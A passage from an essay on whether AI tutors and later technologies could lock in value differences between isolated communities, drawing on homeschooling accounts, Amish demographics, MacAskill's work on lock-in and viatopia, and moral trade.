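Some children raised in near-total isolation later reject their upbringing. Homeschoolers Anonymous publishes accounts by people from strict homeschooling families. In one, the writer had no television or computer until the age of 15, and the mother limited contact with other children because she saw peer pressure as a great evil. The writer now describes that upbringing very critically. Another account is titled "Apostate". These accounts cannot show how often children raised this way reject their upbringing,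 because people who were happy at home have less reason to write for such a site. The writers' parents also had no AI to help them keep their children isolated.

Losing members does not necessarily end a community, though. Large families let the Amish roughly double their numbers each generation, even with the losses described earlier. Closed groups could therefore survive for a very long time while many of their descendants live elsewhere with different values, even if most family lines eventually included people who lived outside the group.

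The last column of the table lists powers that no family has. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution could pursue almost any values for millions of years, but this requires a large majority of the world's military and economic powers to agree to set it up and let it defend itself. A homeschooling group, by contrast, lives under institutions that other people control. Finnveden and colleagues also write mainly about what is feasible, not what is likely. Their argument about a world government therefore cannot simply be applied to a church.

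### How slow convergence could turn into lock-in

AI tutors might still help make divided values permanent if they kept groups apart until stronger tools arrived. MacAskill calls a similar process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, without ever having planned to last forever. Finnveden and colleagues likewise expect that a group could gradually become more stable and decide only later what to make permanent.

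Longer lives and direct control over what people want would be much stronger tools for preserving a family's values than any AI tutor. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own preferences precisely, and perhaps their children's. A zealot could make his faith immune to any evidence. Parents could have a child who would never want to rebel, so they wouldn't need to watch her. If this became possible, the differences in values between groups at that time could last far longer than any that came from teaching.

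Suppose such tools arrived two generations from now in the earlier example where AI provides half of all outside influence. The town's gap would then be 25 points if each child's parents had set the child's tutor, compared with 13 if children had learned from people as before. If the tools arrived after one generation, the gaps would be 32 and 23 points. Tutors make less difference the sooner the tools arrive, because the groups would have had less time to converge even without tutors. This scenario is much more speculative than anything in the models of cultural transmission, because it depends on several inventions that do not exist and on groups choosing to use them on themselves.

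An agreement between groups could also make their differences permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals who distrust each other could design AI systems to enforce a compromise. Many defenders of pluralism would like a treaty that guaranteed every community control over its own schools. But if AI systems enforced it forever, it could remove the outside pressure that once led communities to change, and future children would have had no say in it.

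### Would many frozen communities keep moral questions open?

MacAskill fears lock-in mainly because people have always been wrong about some important moral questions and probably still are. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues against aiming for any particular ideal society, because past utopias look terrible to later generations. He proposes aiming for a state from which people could find their way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. In such a state, many futures would probably remain possible, people would have help and encouragement to reflect on their values, and debate would be arranged so that better arguments win over time. *Why Viatopia is Important* adds that having several well-developed plans for such a state would encourage people to debate them before acting on whichever came first.

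A world of many frozen communities would meet only some of these conditions. It would preserve a wide range of outlooks, which is better than having a single wrong outlook everywhere. But its members would not be reflecting, and a good argument discovered in one community could not reach the others. If outsiders could visit, ask questions and join, the variety would be useful to them, though still not to the children inside.

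MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new generations who grow up without having their moral views steered too heavily. An AI tutor that follows strict instructions and teaches a child from the age of five has this effect, and so does a general assistant that gives every child in the world the same advice. By this standard, the devout boy's tutor is safer if the boy can later hear the secular case from people who believe it.

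Differences in values can last even when communities keep exploring alternatives. If reflection gradually moves their values in different directions, two communities that both keep thinking could be further apart in 300 years than two that never think at all. A community might also keep its values because it has carefully considered the alternatives. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish this from a rash decision that nobody can undo. λ does not distinguish them either. Researchers would have to find out whether a community ever changes in response to a new argument, and what happens to a member who does.

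Fixed differences may be acceptable if groups can bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with different moral views could often each get most of what they want through trade. Someone who cares about litter and someone who cares about recycling can each agree to do what the other values, and both then think the world has improved. Devout and secular groups could make similar bargains without either changing its mind. But adults would negotiate these bargains, and a child who came to disagree with her own side would be bound by terms she had no part in setting.

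Keeping exploration open might require making some things permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting and moral reflection. For the town, that could mean a lasting guarantee that every child learns that other ways of life exist and may leave as an adult, with everything else open to change. Someone would still have to impose the guarantee on communities that reject it. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) objects that MacAskill is acting as a partial legislator for humanity without anyone's consent. It also distinguishes his wish to preserve a plurality of values in order to avoid early lock-in from an acceptance that moral differences are deeply entrenched. A community that regards its faith as settled truth may be willing to live peacefully beside others but refuse to treat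 that faith as one experiment among many.
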